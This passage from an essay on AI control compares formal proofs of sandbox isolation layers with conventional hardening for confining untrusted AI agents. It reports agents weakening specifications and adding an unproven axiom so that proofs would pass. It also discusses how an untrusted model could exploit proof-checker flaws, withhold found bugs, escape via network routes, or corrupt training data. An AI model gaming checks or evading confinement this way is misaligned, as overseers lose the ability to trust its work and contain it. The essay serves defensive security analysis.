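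The software company can therefore rent a verified hypervisor without paying for a proof of its own, and AWS handles the maintenance. Moving takes fairly little work, since the company has to choose a machine with a Graviton5 processor and rebuild any software it had compiled for Intel chips.

In return, the company has to accept the specification, assumptions and hardware that AWS has chosen. It can't add its own requirement, such as "the agent's machine may send data only to the monitor's machine", and have AWS prove it. It has to enforce that with network settings that the proof doesn't cover. It also can't speed up the unfinished proof work on PCI devices or move the engine to another processor.

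A company that builds its own verified layer can decide all of this, but it needs people who can design the proof. Even with AI agents to help, that is hard to justify for a single coding agent. It is more plausible for an AI developer that runs its own data centers and doesn't want its most sensitive models on anyone else's machines.

### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

The usual defense of letting an AI model write the proof for software that will confine AI models is that it doesn't matter who wrote a proof. A proof checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic, so it should reject a bad proof from a hostile model just as it rejects an honest mistake. Kleppmann argues that this makes proofs an especially good use of language models, because a model that makes something up has to try again. People still have to trust the checker and review the specification, but they don't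 have to read the proof.

The specification also doesn't have to list every possible attack. Suppose it states that the file server returns only files from the shared folder. If the agent could inject its own code into the server, it could make the server return some other file, which the specification forbids. A proof that the server always meets its specification therefore rules out code injection, including by techniques nobody has invented yet. This works for any attack whose effects the specification can describe, which doesn't include timing leaks.

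For xv6, the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the official processor model. A reviewer can skip more than 1.2 million lines of agent-written material, but reviewing the definitions is still substantial work because they are about 70% as long as the kernel. About 3,000 lines of the definitions describe memory and devices, and a team could reuse them for another kernel on the same hardware.

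### Wrong specifications

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent writing software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, swapped two fields in the step that produces the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because none of them covered the order of the fields. Only a test against OpenSSH, an existing SSH program written by others, exposed the mistake. The agent's program could open a connection, but the first encrypted message failed.

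The xv6 project came close to a worse error. Its theorem about surviving a power failure assumed that the computer had a fresh disk whenever it restarted, so it proved nothing about recovering the user's files. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it. They discovered the problem near the end, when they asked whether every part of the project was finished.

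Nothing suggests that either agent meant to deceive anyone, but an untrusted model might do the same thing on purpose. The xv6 agents also took shortcuts. Early on, when specifications and proofs shared a file, they often weakened a specification to make its proof easier. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because the function had a bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. In response, the researchers put specifications in separate files and had the checker list every axiom behind the main theorem.

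An agent's own tests are weak protection against faults. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs to check other software's answers, and several faults remained after the agents' tests had passed. One program had a correct proof but could still print the wrong verdict, because the proof didn't cover the printed output. Independent reviews found such faults, as did tests that compared separate programs or planted errors to see whether they would be detected.

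A specification can also be wrong about the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences from their model. Many were harmless. But the original proofs, though valid, relied on the model's assumption that a disk handles requests in order. The emulated disk didn't, so the researchers had to correct the model and repair the proofs.

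### Flaws in the checker

Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that it was "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. In July 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, fixed a flaw that let a malicious file get any statement accepted as a theorem. The flaw worked even with an extra tool meant to catch such tricks (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A separately written checker also accepted the false proof, because Kumar had exploited an unrelated flaw in that checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar flaws in Isabelle, which checks the proofs of both seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine.

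AI models can also find these flaws. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI model helped find one in Lean, and AI testing found three more. An OpenAI agent used one of those to write two different proofs of a false statement. Lean's developers have fixed all four flaws.

Rushby suggested allowing a one in 100,000 chance that a checker accepts a false theorem. That may be reasonable when the proof's authors are honest, because an honest mistake is unlikely to hit exactly the flaw in the checker that would let it through. It is much too optimistic when a capable model is looking for such a flaw to exploit.

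A second checker still makes the attack harder, especially if it uses a different logic and shares no code with the first. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate their whole proof from Rocq, their original proof assistant, into Lean. A false proof would now have to exploit flaws in both checkers. The translation also exposed an error in the tool that converts the processor model for Lean.

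Flaws in a checker are also easier to recover from than most security failures. A company can keep its proofs and rerun them after someone repairs the checker. For xv6, rerunning them takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. A proof that relied on the flaw would then fail, but the untrusted model might already have been running behind the faulty layer for months.

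## Is effort better spent on proof or on conventional hardening?

Proofs and bug hunting both take less work with AI, so workload alone no longer decides between them. An operator with one security team and one year still has to choose. People who would choose differently mostly disagree about where breaches come from, how strong the attacker is and how fast the system changes.

### Where breaches come from

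A proof addresses only one of several places where a system can go wrong, as Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, distinguishes four levels at which people describe a system:

| Level | What it contains | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What should always or never be true | The company's source code never reaches an outsider |
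| Specification | An exact account of what the system does | No virtual machine reads or changes another's memory |
| Implementation | The code | The hypervisor |
| Reality | What happens on the actual machine | A server whose processor may have a flaw |

The proof shows that the code meets its specification, but the specification can omit the security property that matters. For example, an agent could send the source code out through package requests without touching anyone else's memory. The processor may also not behave as the proof assumes. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on *threat modeling*, which means listing what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

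The computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars is a good example of the lower gap. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the system. The tool could rule out certain design errors but not a defective transistor, and it did not address most of the other ways a landing can fail.

Some advocates of proof accept much of this. In *How to solve secure program synthesis*, Dougherty concedes that it is hard to choose what to specify, since anything can turn out to be a security issue, even the design of a user interface. On this view, a proof closes the gap between code and specification but doesn't guarantee security. It adds another imperfect layer of defense, with different weaknesses from the others.

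So far, the 2026 incidents support the skeptics of verification. In most of the cases the Coalition for Secure AI lists, the agent used network access that somebody had given it, deliberately or by mistake, rather than breaking out of a sandbox.

The best reply comes from tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how researchers fed random programs to C compilers, including CompCert, and reported 325 bugs. CompCert's bugs were where Hatfield-Dodds would look for them, in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in the compiler's model of the hardware. But about six years of processor time turned up no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where every other compiler the researchers tested had some. CompCert's developers later verified the front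 end as well.

Hatfield-Dodds's harshest criticism is also aimed at more ambitious proofs than those in an isolation layer, such as proofs about a neural network's billions of parameters or about an AI system's effects on the physical world. An isolation proof needs neither, because it holds no matter what program runs inside. Hatfield-Dodds says that verification belongs in the portfolio, and broadly favors using AI to write verified software.

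Counts of past incidents can also be a poor guide to future ones. An agent with a misconfigured route to the internet does not need to attack the hypervisor to get out. Once operators close the easy routes, a capable agent that still tries to escape has to use a harder one, and flaws in isolation code should then cause a larger share of the breaches. The 2026 record is a good reason to fix configurations first, but it is much weaker evidence about how useful a proof will be after that.

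### How strong the attacker is

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect AI systems to surpass the best human hackers. They argue that such an AI will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities in any system that hasn't been proven safe, but that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. A correct proof therefore keeps its value as attackers improve, unlike testing and patching.

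Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* adds the familiar point that attackers need one good bug while defenders have to find them all. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and its developers' tools find each one with 90% probability, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 20 is 12%. Tools that find each flaw with 99% probability raise the chance to 82%. Galois cites Mozilla, which used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. The fixes greatly improved Firefox, but they also show how many bugs years of skilled work had missed.

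However, a flaw the defenders missed does harm only if the attacker finds it. When both sides use the same AI models, the remaining flaws are mostly ones those models are bad at finding, so the defenders are better off than the 12% suggests. The asymmetry is most serious when the attacker has better tools than the defenders.

An AI developer's most capable model may well be the untrusted one in the sandbox, while the tools it fully trusts may be older and weaker. The developer could ask the new model to look for flaws in the sandbox, but the model might report nineteen and withhold a twentieth, and nobody could tell from the report. If the same model writes a proof instead, a checker can test whether the proof is complete. This seems to be the strongest AI-control-specific argument for proof, because it holds even if conventional bug hunting works very well when honest people do it.

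The argument from a strong attacker has limits, because a theorem blocks only the attacks it covers and a stronger attacker moves on to timing, faulty hardware or people. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond by proving much more. They want computer chips that run only programs that come with a proof, and DNA synthesis machines that work only with a proof that the product is safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the DNA proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the material in human cells does. There is much less disagreement about an isolation layer, because people already have usable models of the processor and its memory.

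The flaws that people and AI models found in Lean in 2026 show that Tegmark and Omohundro's further claim, that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, is overstated. With a perfect kernel, the software company would still be patching its package server, the program that serves the shared folder, and the gate in front of its monitor, so Galois also goes too far when it calls a correctness proof the last patch anyone needs.

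### How fast the system changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, so it is less useful if the program will soon be replaced. In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity*, Shlegeris considers an AI company that does its own research with 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI programmer running at 30 times human speed. The risk depends partly on what these agents are allowed to work on.

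In the optimistic scenario, the agents are ordinary users of the company's computers. They submit jobs to a scheduler, which runs each job with limited permissions, and they don't modify the scheduler or the hypervisors. In the pessimistic scenario, they rewrite the operating-system kernel, the scheduler, the router software and the drivers that connect the graphics processors. Every rewrite adds code that nobody has tested for long, written by the agents it is supposed to confine.

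Shlegeris gives several reasons why a company might let this happen:

- *Speed.* Agents might make security-critical code run much faster, and a company in a race would be tempted to accept the result.
- *New hardware.* Networking equipment for AI is changing quickly, and some of it needs new code that bears on security.
- *Security itself.* A company might distrust off-the-shelf software, or suddenly rebuild its data center to improve physical protection, and so write a lot of new code in a hurry.

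Isolation can also disappear without any rewriting. Human researchers work in separate containers, which waste some computing power but keep colleagues from breaking each other's work. Agents could coordinate more carefully than people do, so a company might put many of them on one server, or even under one user account, to save the waste. It would then have given up the boundary that a proof could have been about. (Shlegeris notes an opposite effect too. Agents don't mind tedious permission systems, so a company could impose much finer limits on them than human staff would put up with.)

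A mild version of this trade has already happened in Claude Cowork, which at first ran the entire agent inside its virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out some of the user's local tools, because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine and some needed to reach other programs on the computer. Anthropic judges that moving the loop had little effect on security, which is plausible because the code still runs behind the same boundary. But designs keep changing for practical reasons like these after someone has analyzed them.

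The reply to the objection that code keeps changing is that machines can redo the proofs. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes proofs that Galois wrote for the encryption code that protects traffic to AWS. The proofs run again after every change, so an incorrect version can't enter production, and the engineers who edit the code often need no help from a proof expert. Agents have also repaired the proof of an entire kernel, xv6, after each update, usually in about half an hour.

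Weaker proofs scale to much larger programs. According to Fisher and colleagues, Facebook's INFER tool handles millions of lines of code and checks most changes in under ten minutes, but it rules out only a few kinds of error, such as the use of missing data. A company that changes its code quickly could therefore apply weak proofs to almost all of it and reserve strong proofs for a few parts.

Automatic checking works only when the new code is meant to do the same job as the old code. If the company decides that two agents should share memory, the old theorem is false of the new system, and somebody has to decide what the new theorem should be. Shlegeris remains quite unsure how much infrastructure AI companies will rewrite. The infrastructure engineers Shlegeris consulted were also unsure, and most of them hadn't thought about this future in much detail.

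Shlegeris also points out that AI agents could do great harm as ordinary users, without breaking any boundary. An agent that generates training data could quietly corrupt it. One with access to a powerful model's weights could start an unauthorized copy inside the company. Neither proof nor conventional hardening would stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job, so these serious risks are a reason to spend the money on monitoring instead of either one.

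### Smallness or proof?

Verified kernels are also very small, which improves security by itself. If most of the security benefit comes from being small, an operator could get most of it from a small kernel without a proof.

*MultiK* (2019) tests how much removing kernel code can do without any proof. The system gives each application its own copy of the Linux kernel, without the code that the application doesn't use. For 23 published vulnerabilities in one version of Linux, fine-grained cutting removed the vulnerable code in about 20 cases on average, and a coarser method, based on which system calls an application makes, removed it in 17. The vulnerabilities that remained tended to be in code that every application needs, which is also the code an attacker can always reach. The applications in the test had narrow, predictable jobs, and a coding agent that runs compilers and whatever else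 it downloads would need to keep more of the kernel.

*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) makes the most direct comparison, examining how each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 would have affected a system built on a *microkernel*. Linux runs its drivers, file systems and network code inside the kernel, so a flaw in any of them can expose the whole machine. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and runs everything else as separate programs with few rights.

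Biggs and colleagues imagined an operating system with all of Linux's features built on seL4, and on top of it a security-critical application that needs the network, stored files and a display. Two of them classified each vulnerability separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three of the vulnerabilities had too little information to classify, which left 112:

| Effect on the application | Number | Share |
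|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the microkernel design | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but some data could still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| No change | 5 | 4% |

A flaw in a driver for wireless devices is typical of the top row. In Linux, it could give an attacker control of the whole kernel, but if the driver ran as a separate program, the attacker would gain only the driver's few rights. The second row lists flaws in jobs that any kernel must do itself, such as controlling access to memory. One flaw in the last row let an attacker replace the software that starts the machine, which runs before any kernel.

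The system's structure thus eliminated almost three times as many vulnerabilities as the proof did. It also accounts for the 62 that became less severe. Anyone with a limited budget for isolation should take this seriously, particularly since Heiser, one of seL4's creators, would have had no reason to play down the proof.

The study has weaknesses. The system was hypothetical, and the classification assumes an application designed to distrust the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the 11% for verification. Some of the 12 flaws might never have occurred in a small kernel even without verification, because it has less code.

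The count also understates the case for proof, because it covers flaws in Linux but not those a new microkernel would have. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that seL4's developers found 160 bugs in its C code, 16 during testing and 144 during verification. The 144 amount to about 17 bugs per thousand lines after testing, in one of the smallest and most carefully designed kernels. Not all of them would have been exploitable, and seL4 was new code at the time. But Heiser notes that three older commercial systems based on microkernels without such proofs, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have all had critical vulnerabilities.

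A raw count of flaws also hides how the value of a proof depends on the attacker. Suppose a system contained all 45 of the flaws in the top two rows, and an attacker could find and use each one with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker succeeds with at least one is then:

| Chance of using any given flaw | All 45 flaws | Microkernel design (12 left) | Verified microkernel (0 left) |
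|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 99% | 72% | 0% |

Against the weaker attacker, the design removes 25 percentage points of risk and the proof removes 11. Against the stronger one, the design removes 27 and the proof removes 72. The 12 flaws left by the design account for most of the risk in the second case because a strong attacker is likely to find at least one of them. This is the sound part of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, and it applies to any attacker capable of finding one of a few remaining flaws, even one that is not superintelligent. The zero risk left after the proof covers only these kinds of flaw and assumes that the proof's own conditions hold.

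In practice, conventional hardening also comes before proof. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. AI agents have reduced the work in each step, but a system still has to be small before anyone can prove much about it. Fisher and colleagues advise using testing to remove the obvious bugs before starting a proof, because finding them through proof takes a lot of effort. An operator that begins with conventional hardening has therefore done part of the work a later proof would need.

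### What the HACMS attackers tried

The helicopter test that Klein and colleagues describe was part of HACMS, a US military research program. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the program to find out whether vehicles rebuilt with formal methods would resist professional attackers. Fisher and colleagues, who include people from DARPA, give the fullest account of what the attackers had to work with.

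To set a baseline, the program first gave attackers six weeks with each original vehicle, including its documents and source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves.

Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what the program called high-assurance code, most of it in languages that prevent memory errors. They proved that the vehicle would discard any message that was malformed or sent without the right credentials, and would eventually act on every proper message it received. The attackers got another six weeks with full access to the source code, and this time they could not break in.

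In the next phase, the researchers made the problem harder by adding an unverified camera application running on Linux, because real vehicles contain software that nobody is going to rewrite. They used seL4 to isolate the application from the critical code. Boeing engineers set up the full-size helicopter similarly. The attackers now started with administrator rights in the Linux partition, roughly the position of an untrusted coding agent that has taken over its virtual machine. After six weeks, they had neither escaped the partition nor disrupted the flight of either vehicle. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

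These results are impressive, and the second phase is unusually relevant to AI control. But the tests don't show that proof made the quadcopter's flight software "unbreakable", as Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), a commentary by two former White House technology officials, concludes. A flaw that such a team has an even chance of finding in six weeks is equally likely to be missed. Heiser adds that DARPA invited visitors to a 2021 hacking conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. That widened the range of attackers, but they could also have missed a flaw.

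The attackers were also not allowed to touch the vehicles or attack the hardware, which the program assumed to be correct. They were asked to break in, break out and interfere with the flight, so the results provide little evidence about slow leaks of secrets through timing, which matter more for an AI model than for a helicopter.

HACMS had no comparison group, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for choosing between proof and hardening. The researchers changed the processor, the programming languages, the message checks and the division into partitions, and nobody attacked a version with the same redesign but no proofs. The rebuilt quadcopter had already withstood attack in the first phase, before it used seL4. Memory-safe code and strict message checks may explain much of that result. HACMS is good evidence that the combination works, but weak evidence of how much the proofs contributed.

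### Three operators

The choice comes out differently for different operators, and a rough calculation shows why. Take *b* from the earlier risk model, the chance that the agent has a usable unwatched path. Let *s* be the share of *b* that comes from flaws in code that a proof would cover. Assume that a proof cuts that share tenfold and leaves the rest alone, so it removes 0.9 × *s* of the total. Assume that the same effort spent on conventional work, including patching, testing, removing features and checking every configured route, would halve *b*. Then the proof removes more if

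0.9 × *s* > 0.5, or *s* > 56%

So the operator has to judge whether more than about half of its unwatched risk comes from flaws the proof would cover. The values of *b* and *s* below are guesses, used only to illustrate the comparison.

| Operator | *b* now | *s* | *b* after a proof | *b* after conventional work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory renting machines | 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 5% |
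| Large developer with fast-changing clusters | 10% | 30% | 7.3% | 5% |
| Fixed high-security site | 2% | 80% | 0.56% | 1% |

The small laboratory should start with conventional work, because it has few engineers and its cloud provider already looks after the hypervisor. The likely mistakes are in its own setup, such as a forgotten network route, a password the agent can reach or a missed update. It should also avoid building its own security components. In Anthropic's experience, the standard ones, including gVisor and the hypervisors, were dependable, and the failures came in parts the company had written itself. The boundary around a standard hypervisor can fail too. The trade publication Forkast reports a later flaw that allowed escape from Claude Cowork's virtual machine on a user's computer, but it also blames custom code that connects agents to their surroundings.

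The answer reverses if the laboratory runs its agents in containers that share one kernel. Then most of its risk may well come from flaws in that kernel, and it should move the agents into virtual machines before doing anything else. A verified hypervisor would be best, but an ordinary one would bring much of the gain. The choice also depends on how long the work takes. If the laboratory's software already runs on Arm processors, switching to a rented server with a verified hypervisor might take a day. Removing 0.9 percentage points of risk is well worth a day's work, even if a year of other work would remove five.

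For the large developer, conventional work also comes first, but by a smaller margin. Its *s* is higher because its agents are more capable and it runs more of its own isolation code, but the increase is limited because much of that code will change before anyone could finish proving it. The developer can use its best trusted tools to search each new version for flaws, and it can ban agents from editing the code that confines them.

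Two developments could change the answer for this operator. First, the code might change less often, as in Shlegeris's optimistic version, or agents might be able to repair its proofs as quickly as they did for xv6. More of the risk would then be in code with a valid proof, and *s* could exceed 56%. Second, bug hunting might become less effective. With *s* at 30%, a proof removes 27% of the unwatched risk, so it is the better use of effort once another year of conventional work would remove less than that. The developer can check its own records to see whether each new search still finds serious flaws, although a search that finds none could also mean that the tools can't detect the flaws that remain.

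The large developer can use proof for some parts and conventional hardening for others. It could prove the few small parts that rarely change, such as the gate that holds outgoing data until the monitor approves it. For agents limited to a few actions, it could also prove the agent framework and rely on conventional hardening for the layers beneath it, as Moon and Varshney suggest. Someone also has to decide to do the work. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026), a newsletter on this subject, assumes by default that progress in generating secure programs will not reach AI security, partly to provoke readers into proving that assumption wrong.

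A proof is more useful at the fixed high-security site. The site has no internet connection, a short list of permitted channels and a configuration that may stay the same for years, so most of the causes behind the 2026 incidents are already absent. The remaining risk is largely in the isolation code itself. seL4's confidentiality proof requires restrictions such as fixed schedules and permanent channels, but these barely limit a site like this. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 for such static uses, in which designers settle every connection between components in advance. Its components are small enough to make further proofs realistic. For example, one network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device.

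Heiser also concedes that good designs on seL4 have required rare expertise, and that most successful projects so far have involved its creators or their former students. A site that can't hire such people may not get the protection it is paying for, though LionsOS and similar systems are meant to make good designs easier to produce.

Hardware is the most likely reason the answer would reverse. If the site has to run large models on many processor cores and graphics processors, the available proofs cover only a small part of what separates one program from another, and *s* drops well below 80%. The answer would also reverse if half of the site's 2% came from staff, visitors and deliveries, because *s* then couldn't be more than 50%. In that case, the next year's money should go to guards and inspections.
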